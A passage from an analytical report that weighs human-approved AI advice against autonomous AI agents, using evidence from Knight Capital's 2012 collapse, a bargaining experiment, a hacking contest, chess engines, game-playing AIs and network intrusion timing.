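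The clearest beneficiary was Getco, a high-frequency trading firm. Knight was the designated market maker for about 680 securities on two New York exchanges, and the exchanges assigned all of them to Getco on 6 August, as Hedgeweek's *Knight Capital to resume NYSE and NYSE MKT designated market maker responsibilities* (2012) reported. Knight got them back a week later. By then Getco was also one of six investors who had rescued Knight with $400 million in exchange for 73% of the company.

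Berkowitz and McCrank (2012) reported in *Knight regains market share, under pressure over rescue* that Knight and its bankers approached around 90 possible investors in five days. One person at the firm said it would have been out of business without a deal before the market opened on Monday. Citadel, another automated rival, offered a $500 million loan in return for a stake in Knight and control of its currency-trading platform, but Knight declined.

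The rescue brought many customers back. Daily volume in Knight's trading service for large investors fell by almost half in August, then rose by 82% in September, according to The Trade's *Knight Capital’s algo trading unit rebounds after loss* (2012), so rivals kept much of the diverted business for only a few weeks. Getco, a firm at least as automated as Knight, made a more lasting gain by taking over Knight's market position. In late November it was offering $3.50 a share for the whole firm, The Trade reported, and the two companies merged in July 2013 under the name KCG Holdings.

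Some of the other rescuers did profit from decisions that people made over several days. The investment bank Jefferies and the private equity firm Blackstone could convert their stakes into shares at $1.50 each, when the market price was about $3. They doubled their money on paper because they had cash and could negotiate over a weekend, and neither had to trade faster than Knight. An advice-only actor with enough capital could have done the same, but it would then have owned part of an automated market maker, so the example is weak evidence for requiring human approval.

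An advice-only market maker waiting for Knight to fail would have gained very little, because brokers needed somewhere to send their orders that same week and three large automated firms were ready to take them. A slow firm would have better prospects if it had only one fast rival, or if one fault disabled all the fast firms at once. The crash of 6 May 2010 is a better test of the second case. A slow firm might also gain if customers became willing to accept slower service after an accident. Knight's customers could have chosen slower service in August 2012, but by the end of September many were sending their orders to Knight again.

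## The same AI as adviser and as agent: a bargaining game and a hacking contest

The London trading data show what a delay costs, but not how well people use an AI's advice, because nobody in those races had time to read any. Two experiments published in February 2026 give some evidence on this. Each used the same language models as advisers to people and as agents, so neither side had a better model. Advice-only actors can fall behind in such a comparison because approval takes time, or because people change good advice for the worse. These two problems need different remedies, and the experiments only partly separate them.

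### Trading chips in groups of three

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 324 people online to play a bargaining game in groups of three, and analysed the 243 whose groups finished every game. Each player started with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours were worth different amounts to different players, and each player knew only their own values. If a red chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 80 cents to another player, handing it over creates 60 cents of surplus, and the chips given in return determine how the two players split it.

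On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two accepted or declined in private, and if both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, three for each player. The researchers scored each group by dividing the surplus it created by the most it could have created if everyone's values had been known, so a perfect score is 1.

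Every group played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, edit or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted, so this report also counts it as an adviser. The delegate was an agent that made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see their choice.

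For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment, under the same rules and for the same pay. Those groups averaged 0.537. The model averaged 0.595 in simulations where it played all three seats, so it was somewhat better at the game than people.

| Help available | Group score | Change from no AI | p-value | p-value corrected for three comparisons | Players who preferred it |
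|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | – | – | – | 21% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

Players liked the adviser best, most often because it helped them play well, and many also wanted to stay in control. But only the delegate seems to have raised the group's score, by 0.084, or about 16% of the score without AI. The standard error is 0.040, and the 95% interval runs from almost nothing (0.006) to 0.162. Zhu and colleagues call this gain significant in their summary, but it is not significant after correcting for testing three forms of help, and their detailed results list it as a suggestive trend. The earlier groups are also a weaker comparison than groups assigned at random in the same experiment.

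Comparing the delegate directly with the adviser avoids that second problem, because the same groups played with both. They scored 0.078 higher with the delegate. That difference is a little more than twice its standard error, which can be estimated at roughly 0.033 from the spread of scores between games. This is fairly good evidence that the delegate worked better in this game, though it too would probably fall just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

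### How much the human filter explains

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the way people filtered the model's advice. People tended to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and smaller trades than the model suggested. With the adviser, they asked for help on 55% of their proposals. They sent about 71% of the recommended offers unchanged and edited the rest, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. As a result, only about 39% of all proposals in those games were sent as the model wrote them, compared with 49% in games with the delegate. The coach had even less influence. Only 31% of users changed an offer after its comments, and when answering other players' offers, users kept their first decision 96% of the time.

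The trades only partly support this explanation. Trades that began with the adviser's help were nearly as good as the delegate's, with an average joint gain for the two traders of 3.20 compared with 3.29, and there were almost as many of them (158 compared with 160). If editing did most of the damage, they should have been much worse. Trades that people proposed without any AI differed more between the two sets of games. The adviser games had 157 of these, with an average gain of 2.68, and the delegate games had 186, with an average of 3.11. By this count, almost nine tenths of the extra surplus in the delegate games came from people's own proposals.

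Zhu and colleagues suggest that the AI delegates' good offers improved people's own offers. But the adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, and unassisted proposals did not improve in those games. The researchers acknowledge that strong bargainers may instead have been more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over the move. People who used the adviser also became choosier, accepting 40% of the offers they received, compared with 50% for players in the same games who did without it. People did filter the AI's advice in this experiment, but their edits to its offers probably did little harm.

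The model's response time also complicates the result. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the model took 10.6 seconds on average to answer. This left players with the adviser less time to read and edit its recommendation, whereas the delegate made the move itself. Zhu and colleagues think the wait led people to make quick moves of their own, so some apparently poor judgement may be due to a lack of time. They propose stopping the clock while the model works, which would separate the two effects.

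They also had a slightly better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rejected it because it took more than 40 seconds to answer. An agent could have waited that long and still moved in time, but a person with an adviser would have had less than 20 seconds left to read the advice. When the deadline is fixed, reserving time for human review can therefore force an advice-only actor to use a weaker model.

### Why the game was not a contest between adviser and agent

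All three players in a game had access to the same form of help, so nobody with an adviser faced a rival with a delegate. Because players moved in turn, an agent could not win a trade by being faster. A trade needed the consent of both sides, so a player could do well only by making offers that someone else wanted to accept.

In the delegate games, players who never delegated a proposal averaged 0.218 of the maximum, compared with 0.201 for those who did. The 0.218 is 21.6% more than the 0.179 that players averaged without AI. That difference may be luck (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and it may reflect who chose to play unaided, but there is no sign in these averages that other people's agents exploited the players who never delegated.

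These figures also weaken the claim that delegating benefits the individual. Access to the delegate raised the average player's score by 0.028, with a corrected p-value of 0.20. About 65% of players used it for at least one proposal, so Zhu and colleagues divide 0.028 by 0.65 to get a gain of 0.043 per user. This is correct only if the other 35% gained nothing, but they seem to have gained more than the users. Measured directly, users averaged only 0.022 above the score without AI. The researchers describe the individual gain as suggestive and warn that it mixes the effect of a player's own delegate with that of everyone else's.

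The result therefore applies best to contests where agents can create value that both sides share, such as negotiations over a supply contract. In the London races, by contrast, the winner's gain on an out-of-date quote came from the quote's owner.

### A 24-hour hacking contest

Security students and professionals often train in capture-the-flag contests, where each task hides a piece of text (the flag) that a team can find only by solving a security problem. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 17-task contest on a university campus. The tasks were new, so no model could have seen them in training. Each was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, for a total of 7,700. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three models from Anthropic's Claude family. The assistant could suggest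 steps, but people ran the commands on their own machines and submitted the flags.

The researchers gave the same tasks to four agent programs, running each program with each of the three models. Each of the 12 configurations had up to three attempts per task within a spending limit. The best one, which combined a company's unpublished agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 tasks and scored 4,900 points. That would have put it second, behind one human team. The next two configurations would have finished third and fifth.

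Tang and colleagues report that the best agent needed about four hours of running time, roughly a fifth of what the human teams took, and about $96 in model fees, including fees for failed tasks. The agent's time advantage is less certain than its score, because the average times they give for each type of task add up to almost 15 hours for all 17 tasks, including the five it failed. If failed attempts count in full, the agent used about 60% of the contest's 24 hours, although it could have worked on several tasks at once.

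Letting a model act did not guarantee a good result. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 tasks in one agent program but only 3 in another, whose tools worked poorly for interactive tasks. With Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, no program solved more than three. Picking the best of 12 configurations once the results are known also makes the agents look somewhat better than they should, since a company has to choose its agent before entering a contest.

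A vendor's tests of its own product show the same strengths and weaknesses, though these results call for more caution. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor's agent was 799 times as fast as people on the easiest contest tasks but slower than people in three of the four harder groups of tasks.

### What held the students back

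Tang and colleagues concluded that the way students used the assistant often limited them more than the model's ability did. Before the contest, 61% had expected to refine solutions with it, but students most often pasted in the whole task and asked for a solution without giving the necessary background. When this failed, some of the weaker teams repeated the same request.

Among tasks with a clear outcome, participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of those they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for participants with little experience. Both groups had the same models, so model ability cannot explain the difference. Prompting may not explain all of it either, since people who use AI a lot may also know more about security. The researchers saw that security knowledge had a separate benefit. Security experts told the assistant what they suspected and which results mattered, while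 others gave it only the last output.

An agent avoids much of this problem because it collects its own information. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, without relying on a person to recognise which details to pass on. This is a milder form of Gwern's argument about action. The advice-only team gets somewhat worse advice because its AI knows less about the situation.

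The students slowed the work down but added little judgement to the advice itself. Before the contest, most had said they wanted to understand suggested commands before running them. But they took a median of 23 seconds to return the output of a suggested command and 14 seconds to approve a proposed next step, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. An expert who reviewed some of the conversations described people as an interface between the AI and the computer.

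The delay itself was small. The logs contain 2,299 messages from 38 people, or about 60 each, of which perhaps half were the participant's own. Thirty replies at 23 seconds each take less than 12 minutes of a 24-hour contest. This estimate excludes longer pauses for food, sleep or other tasks, which may have taken up far more time. But a flag was worth as many points in the last hour as in the first, so even a long pause mattered only if it left a task unfinished. The contest therefore provides evidence about the quality and amount of work, but almost none about races decided in seconds. In a real intrusion, where a defender may have only minutes, a 23-second delay at every step could be a serious disadvantage.

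The contest was also a single event, and the people in the study were mostly beginners. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Experienced professionals might have given the assistant better information and rejected more of its bad suggestions. The scoreboard also included teams outside the study, some of which may have used other AI tools or none, so second place does not mean that the agent beat all but one of the teams that relied on AI advice.

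### When human review improves the result

People did improve the best agent's score. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to retry the five tasks it had failed, with a person watching and stepping in when needed. They solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700, which would have won the contest. On one of these tasks, the agent had used its whole budget trying to start a program that could not run in its environment. A person told it to stop and examine the program another way, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

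Some of this gain may come from having another attempt, because nobody tested how the agent would have done with the same extra time and no help. The arrangement was also not advice-only, since the agent carried out most steps without approval while a person monitored it and stepped in occasionally. A better example for advice-only actors is a hard task about an unfamiliar device. A student team that added its own knowledge to its requests solved the whole first part and got much further than any agent. Another team gave the assistant less context and made no progress.

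Research on simpler tasks helps explain why human involvement sometimes raises quality and sometimes lowers it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, which is how an advice-only actor works. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

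The average hides opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One of the experiments they discuss used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
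| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can tell two similar birds apart notices when the AI confuses them. But people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling the AI, and will often do so when it is right.

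In the response-window model, these percentages determine how long human review can take before it loses its advantage. For the birds, reviewed advice is 1.23 times as good as the AI's own answers, which offsets a delay of about a fifth of the window *T*. If *T* is one hour, a reviewer can take about 12 minutes before the agent's immediate answer is better. If *T* is one minute, the limit is about 12 seconds. For the hotel reviews, the people with advice did 5% worse than the AI, so an advice-only actor would lose even if approval took no time.

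*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in that review showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that newer systems might remove the average loss. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), where the same three researchers repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments.

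For the new review, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 is not evidence that the loss has grown since 2024, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely and the tasks differ. Some of the studies also count completion time as part of performance, so the average mixes the two losses. Still, it is useful that two largely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, found an effect in the same direction.

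The bargaining game fits the same pattern. The model played better than people, and groups with the adviser scored 0.543, below the 0.595 the model scored when it played every seat. But groups with the delegate scored 0.621, even though people still made about half of the proposals themselves. That is slightly above the score for the model alone, though the difference could be due to chance, and it does not suggest that human decisions in themselves lowered scores.

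Dividing the work may suit both sides better than having a person recheck everything. In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. An advice-only actor can divide the work too, by having people choose the goal, supply facts the AI lacks, and approve its recommendation unless they have a specific reason to reject it. In the hotel-review task, someone who approved every answer would have scored 73% instead of 69%. The loss of quality therefore comes partly from habit and training, which an organisation can change without giving the AI authority to act, though approval would still take time.

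These averages measure how often people and AI get ordinary tasks right. They give little weight to the risk that routine approval lets through a rare mistake that does a hundred times as much damage as the others. A reviewer who lowers accuracy by four percentage points may still be worth having if they stop one disaster like Knight's, but only if they are paying enough attention to notice it. The students rejected almost none of the suggested commands, so they might well have missed a disastrous one.

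## Chess and video games: speed against quality of play

Chess is the contest in which it is easiest to measure how much extra time improves play. Each player has a clock, and a chess program, or *engine*, plays better the longer it calculates. A person who carries out an engine's advice uses up some of that time, so the advice must be good enough to offset the rating points that the lost time would have added.

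### What a rating difference means

Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess federations use. An average club player has about 1,500 points and a player of national standard more than 2,000, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). Only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting a result. A player who is Δ points ahead has an expected score of

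1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

### What twice the thinking time is worth

*Useful data* gives test results from the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that is among the strongest in the world. They played Stockfish 17 (2024) against Stockfish 14 (2021) in two matches of about 72,000 games each, first with equal time and then with four times as much for the older version. Four times the time is two doublings, so half of the fall in Stockfish 17's lead is the value of one doubling.

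| Time per player | Openings | Lead with equal time | Lead when Stockfish 14 has four times as much | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | Balanced | 108 | 11 | 49 |
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | Unbalanced | 165 | 42 | 62 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | Balanced | 72 | 19 | 26 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | Unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 38 |

The unbalanced openings lead to fewer draws because they give one side an advantage from the start. Good play by both sides from a balanced opening usually ends in a draw, so extra time changes fewer results.

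Extra time also helps an engine less when it already has plenty. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured this for a small engine trained on one eight-GPU machine in two and a half days. Its rating rose from 2,456 at 100 searches per move to 2,925 at 1,000, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000. The gain per doubling of searches therefore fell from about 141 points to 57 and then 41. The last two figures may be slightly low because Braun ran the larger search counts partly in parallel, which makes each search a little less informed.

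Older estimates are higher. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, though this figure includes some of the gains from better programming. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

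### The cost of entering moves by hand

Suppose doubling an engine's thinking time adds 60 Elo points. Two players use the same engine in a three-minute game of 60 moves. One lets the engine play by itself, and the other reads its choice and enters it by hand, which takes two seconds a move. Entering moves uses 120 of the second player's 180 seconds, leaving the engine a third of the time to think. That is 1.58 halvings, which lowers the second player's strength by about 95 points (1.58 × 60) and expected score from 0.5 to 0.37.

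In general, if a game allows *t* seconds and the person takes *s* seconds on each of *n* moves, the loss is

60 × log₂(*t* / (*t* − *ns*)).

For 60 moves at two seconds each:

| Time per player | Share left for the engine | Rating points lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | None | Loses on time | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 33% | 95 | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 44 | 0.44 |
| 15 minutes | 87% | 12 | 0.48 |
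| 1 hour | 97% | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 days per move | Over 99.999% | Less than 0.001 | 0.50 |

A player who has two seconds to copy a move hardly has time to judge it. A player who takes ten seconds to consider each move loses the same 95 points in a fifteen-minute game.

The assumed 60 points per doubling is probably too high for a three-minute game between current engines. In Stockfish's longer test games, each side had about a minute and a half for 60 moves, and a doubling was worth 26 to 38 points. At that rate the person would lose 41 to 60 points and could expect to score between 0.41 and 0.44. The engine can also use the two seconds to start analyzing the opponent's likely replies, which would reduce the loss further.

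The person in the original example needs an engine 95 points stronger than the rival's to break even. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 92 points at the shortest time setting between April 2022 and January 2026, so the person's engine would have to be nearly four years ahead. Such a lead makes up for a large time disadvantage. Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 even when the older engine had four times as long, and in the longer games Stockfish 14 needed about sixteen times as long to match it. But anyone can download the latest Stockfish, so a player who relies on better advice has to get it from another source.

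The person's own judgement is one possible source, but giving the person a choice of moves weakens the engine's play. An engine normally looks for the single best move. If it has to rank several, it divides its time among them. Stockfish's developers found that ranking two moves lowered its rating by 97 points in games of about a minute and a half per side, and ranking five lowered it by 235. In fast chess, asking for a second option therefore weakens the engine about as much as cutting its thinking time by two thirds.

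A slow move in chess is worth as much as a fast one until the clock runs out, whereas in the response-window model every delay reduces the value of an answer. The delay hurts a chess player only by leaving less time for calculation, which is why the disadvantage shrinks so quickly as games get longer.

### Human players with engines, 1998 to 2017

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which both players could consult an engine. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and they drew 3–3. At that speed, taking two seconds to enter each move lowers a player's strength by only about three rating points, so the result depended on how well each man used the advice.

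Freestyle chess tournaments from 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines to enter over the internet. Two American amateurs who were good at working with chess software won the first big one, though many observers had expected grandmasters with engines to win. The same year, the correspondence player Arno Nickel beat Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, in a match that took months. He won two games and drew the third, which showed that a person with enough time could still find moves that the best machine missed.

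This advantage did not last. Hydra's operators won the second freestyle tournament, and in a large freestyle event in 2017 an engine came first and the best human-machine team third. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces this change. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, weaker players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, people increasingly lost because they had overruled a good move or clicked on the wrong square, and their contribution shrank to preparing openings. These few tournaments were not a controlled test, since the teams also had different hardware and software, but the trend agrees with what Vaccaro and colleagues found in other tasks, where adding a person helped only if the person was better than the AI.

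### What the person still adds in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have the time that fast players lack. Championship groups run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) have allowed ten moves in 50 days, a limit documented for one group in ICCF's *WC36/ct02*. A player who spends an hour thinking about each move uses less than 1% of that time, and would lose less than one rating point even if each doubling of time were worth 60 points. The engine can keep running while the player thinks. ICCF's current rules require every rated event to allow computer help (ICCF, 2026).

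As engines improved, wins became rare. The tables kept by the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, cover every world championship final up to 2022:

| Final | Years | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% |

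The small drop in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At least 116 of the 120 games among the others were draws. In a chess programming forum post, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) noted that all 55 games finished by late November 2023 in the next final were draws. The results a month later included nine wins, after the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov had died with games unfinished.

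The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two more wins than losses. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Earlier in his career, he could beat players who had engines by doing more research than they did. In one game, the engines of the day favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw, because the defender could blockade the endgame. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, beyond the point where the engines stopped calculating. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece in a shallow search.

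Edwards thinks engines with neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. He thinks people can now improve on engines only in slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can take dozens of moves to show any benefit. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov and spent 37 moves inducing him to push one pawn one square. Forcing the next push would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried a different plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

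In an article about his victory, *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards denied that the best computer had simply won the title, and described his ideas as human in origin but checked by computer. He may be right about particular games. But nobody entered an engine playing alone on equally good hardware, so the results don't show whether he did better than his computer would have. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a real improvement in the advice would win very few games against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes, so the many draws don't prove that people have become useless.

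The time a person takes hardly disadvantages an advice-only actor with days per move, but it is a clear handicap in a three-minute game. Even with days per move, there is little sign that human judgement still improves results, and people still make copying errors. The federation has meanwhile looked for other ways to separate its players. The rules in ICCF (2025) include a tie-break based on predictions made during the game, and the 2026 edition adds a world championship in Chess 960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes prepared openings much less useful.

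### Reaction limits in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In real-time video games, a slow player loses the chance to act as well as time to think. Two AI laboratories built agents for such games in 2018 and 2019 and had to decide how fast to let them play. The disputes over the agents' speed are still instructive, though both systems are old by 2026 standards.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. It chose an action for each of its five characters on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. When OpenAI presented the system in June 2018, its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for a person. OpenAI raised the delay to about 200 milliseconds before the public matches that summer. It said it had seen no change in how the system played, and explained that the system's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. Critics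 pointed out that the system still had an advantage because it received exact positions and health values directly from the game, whereas people had to find them on a screen.

With the longer delay, OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Its reactions were no faster in April, so the improvement must have come from months of further training. This supports OpenAI's view that reflexes were not decisive, although nobody published a match between versions that differed only in their delay.

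DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and commands an army. In matches DeepMind showed in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond. Critics objected that the average was misleading because AlphaStar briefly exceeded 1,000 actions a minute in battles and wasted almost none of them. Many of a professional's actions are repeated clicks that have no effect. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. A version that had to use the camera lost the one live game it played that month.

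DeepMind then tightened the rules in consultation with a professional player. The later AlphaStar had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The game's own counter could record each of these as up to three actions, so by that count short bursts of nearly 800 actions a minute were still possible. Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public server with each of the game's three races. It also lost some games, so it was no longer plainly better than the best professionals. It is hard to say how much of the original 10–0 result came from speed, since the opponents and the training had also changed. DeepMind found that the cap on actions made no difference to a version trained only to imitate people, but such a version was unlikely to exceed human rates anyway.

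The limits made the agents react about as fast as people, but a person who relies on an adviser is still slower. If the AI takes 200 milliseconds to recommend a move and the player takes another 200 to respond, the total delay is twice the agent's, even if the player spends no time thinking. Nobody could approve 7.5 recommendations a second for even one character. An adviser could still help with slower decisions, such as which part of the map to attack next, while the player handled the fighting without advice.

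## Network intrusions: attackers at machine speed, defenders at human speed

In a real intrusion, a defender's response loses value as the intruder moves deeper into the network, whereas the campus hacking contest had no penalty for late answers. How quickly the response loses value depends on the stage of the attack, and some of the most useful defensive decisions have to be made months before the attack begins.

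### Where a defender can act

An intruder needs a way into a network, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or an e-mail that tricks an employee (phishing). The first machine is rarely the real target, so the intruder uses it to find more passwords and reach other machines, until they find something worth stealing or encrypting for ransom. *Breakout time* is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second machine. Before that move, the defender can end the intrusion by disconnecting one computer. Afterwards, the defender may have to find and clean dozens of computers while the intruder is still active.

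The times in minutes and seconds in the table come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and monitoring. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Stage | What the defender can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | Divide the network, restrict accounts, remove old systems, test backups | Months |
| After a flaw becomes public | Install the correction (the patch) or take the affected system offline | Weeks to hours, or none if attackers knew first |
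| After first access | Isolate the first machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds in the fastest case |
| While the intruder moves around | Disable stolen accounts, isolate more machines, block outgoing data | Minutes to days (in one case data theft began within 4 minutes) |
| After the damage | Restore systems from backups, replace passwords and keys | Days to weeks, at a cost for each day offline |

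A five-minute wait for approval hardly matters in the top two rows or the bottom one. Before an attack, advice-only actors can make full use of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. AISI says its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

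Approval accounts for little of the delay in recovery. Microsoft points out that after an intruder has stolen administrators' credentials, staff must replace keys, clean up policies and check permissions before they can trust the login system again. Attackers have also begun to target recovery systems, a director of the security firm Mandiant told the conference covered in Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026). AI can speed up the investigation. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* reports that AI agents rebuilt the sequence of events in hours after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. But faster analysis can't recover a company's data if no intact backup remains.

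### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes is for criminal intrusions in 2025. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figures come from intrusions that its own analysts followed, which are not a random sample, and the company has a commercial interest in alarming potential customers.

Independent evidence on detection and speed is patchy. The Mandiant director said that some attackers were extremely quick while others preferred to stay hidden in a network for a long time. Mandiant, which Google owns, also sells security services, but his description is less dramatic than a single average. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations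 already had'*. Some of them had presumably noticed nothing, so the time they needed to approve a response was irrelevant.

Intrusions were already getting faster before attackers had chatbots, so their speed is also not proof of AI agents. VUB's *Education sector sees massive surge in intrusions* (2021) quotes a passage saying that breakout time had fallen from 4 hours 37 minutes to 1 hour 32 minutes. That threefold acceleration happened more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The further fall to 29 minutes by 2025 is also roughly threefold. If the two sets of figures are comparable, intruders were getting faster at least as quickly before chatbots as afterwards. AI may have helped to keep the trend going.

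The response-window model gives a rough idea of how much a defender loses by waiting. Suppose breakout times follow the model's curve with an average of 29 minutes. The share of intrusions that a defender could still confine to one machine would then be:

| Time from first access to isolation | Share confined to one machine |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 60% |
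| 30 minutes | 36% |
| 1 hour | 13% |

Under the assumed curve, a defender who takes 30 minutes to notice an intrusion and 5 more to approve the isolation confines 30% of intrusions. Removing the approval step raises this to 36%, while keeping it but noticing the intrusion within one minute raises it to 81%. Human approval becomes the main delay only once detection is fast, though it may well take longer than five minutes if someone has to be woken at night.

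### From disclosure to exploitation

The second common measure of speed is the time between the publication of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. The Zero Day Clock, a website supported by well-known security experts, tracks this by comparing the publication date in the US government's vulnerability database with the earliest recorded sign of exploitation. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the median fell from 771 days for 2018 flaws to 68 days for 2021, about 5 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. For 54% of the 2025 flaws, exploitation began on or before the day of publication. The project fits an exponential curve to such figures and forecasts an average of one minute by 2028.

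The Clock covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of all published flaws. Attackers never use most flaws, so the median of zero does not mean that they use a typical flaw at once. The 2026 figure is based on only 44 cases.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticises the Clock's dates, arguing that the project confuses the first attack with the first available attack program, and a flaw's official listing with its actual disclosure. Jericho works on VulnDB, a competing commercial database, which counted 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, whereas the Clock counted 320. Jericho also notes that hardly anyone systematically recorded exploitation in 2018, and concludes that the Clock's chart mainly shows a skew in the data.

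Recorded Future's older study *Vulnerability disclosure delay* supports the point about disclosure dates. It examined 12,517 flaws that the official database first listed in 2016 and 2017, and found that 75% had already been discussed elsewhere online, with a median lead of seven days. If a flaw becomes public on 1 March but enters the database on 8 March and is exploited that day, the Clock records zero days, although defenders had a week.

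Recent years also look faster than they are because slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. The Clock last checked its yearly table on 11 May 2026, when even a flaw published on 1 January 2025 had been public for only 495 days, so a median of 771 days was impossible for 2025. This can't explain the whole drop, because flaws from 2023 had been public for over two years and their median was still about five days. Exploitation has probably become faster, but the size of the change and the forecast of one minute deserve little confidence.

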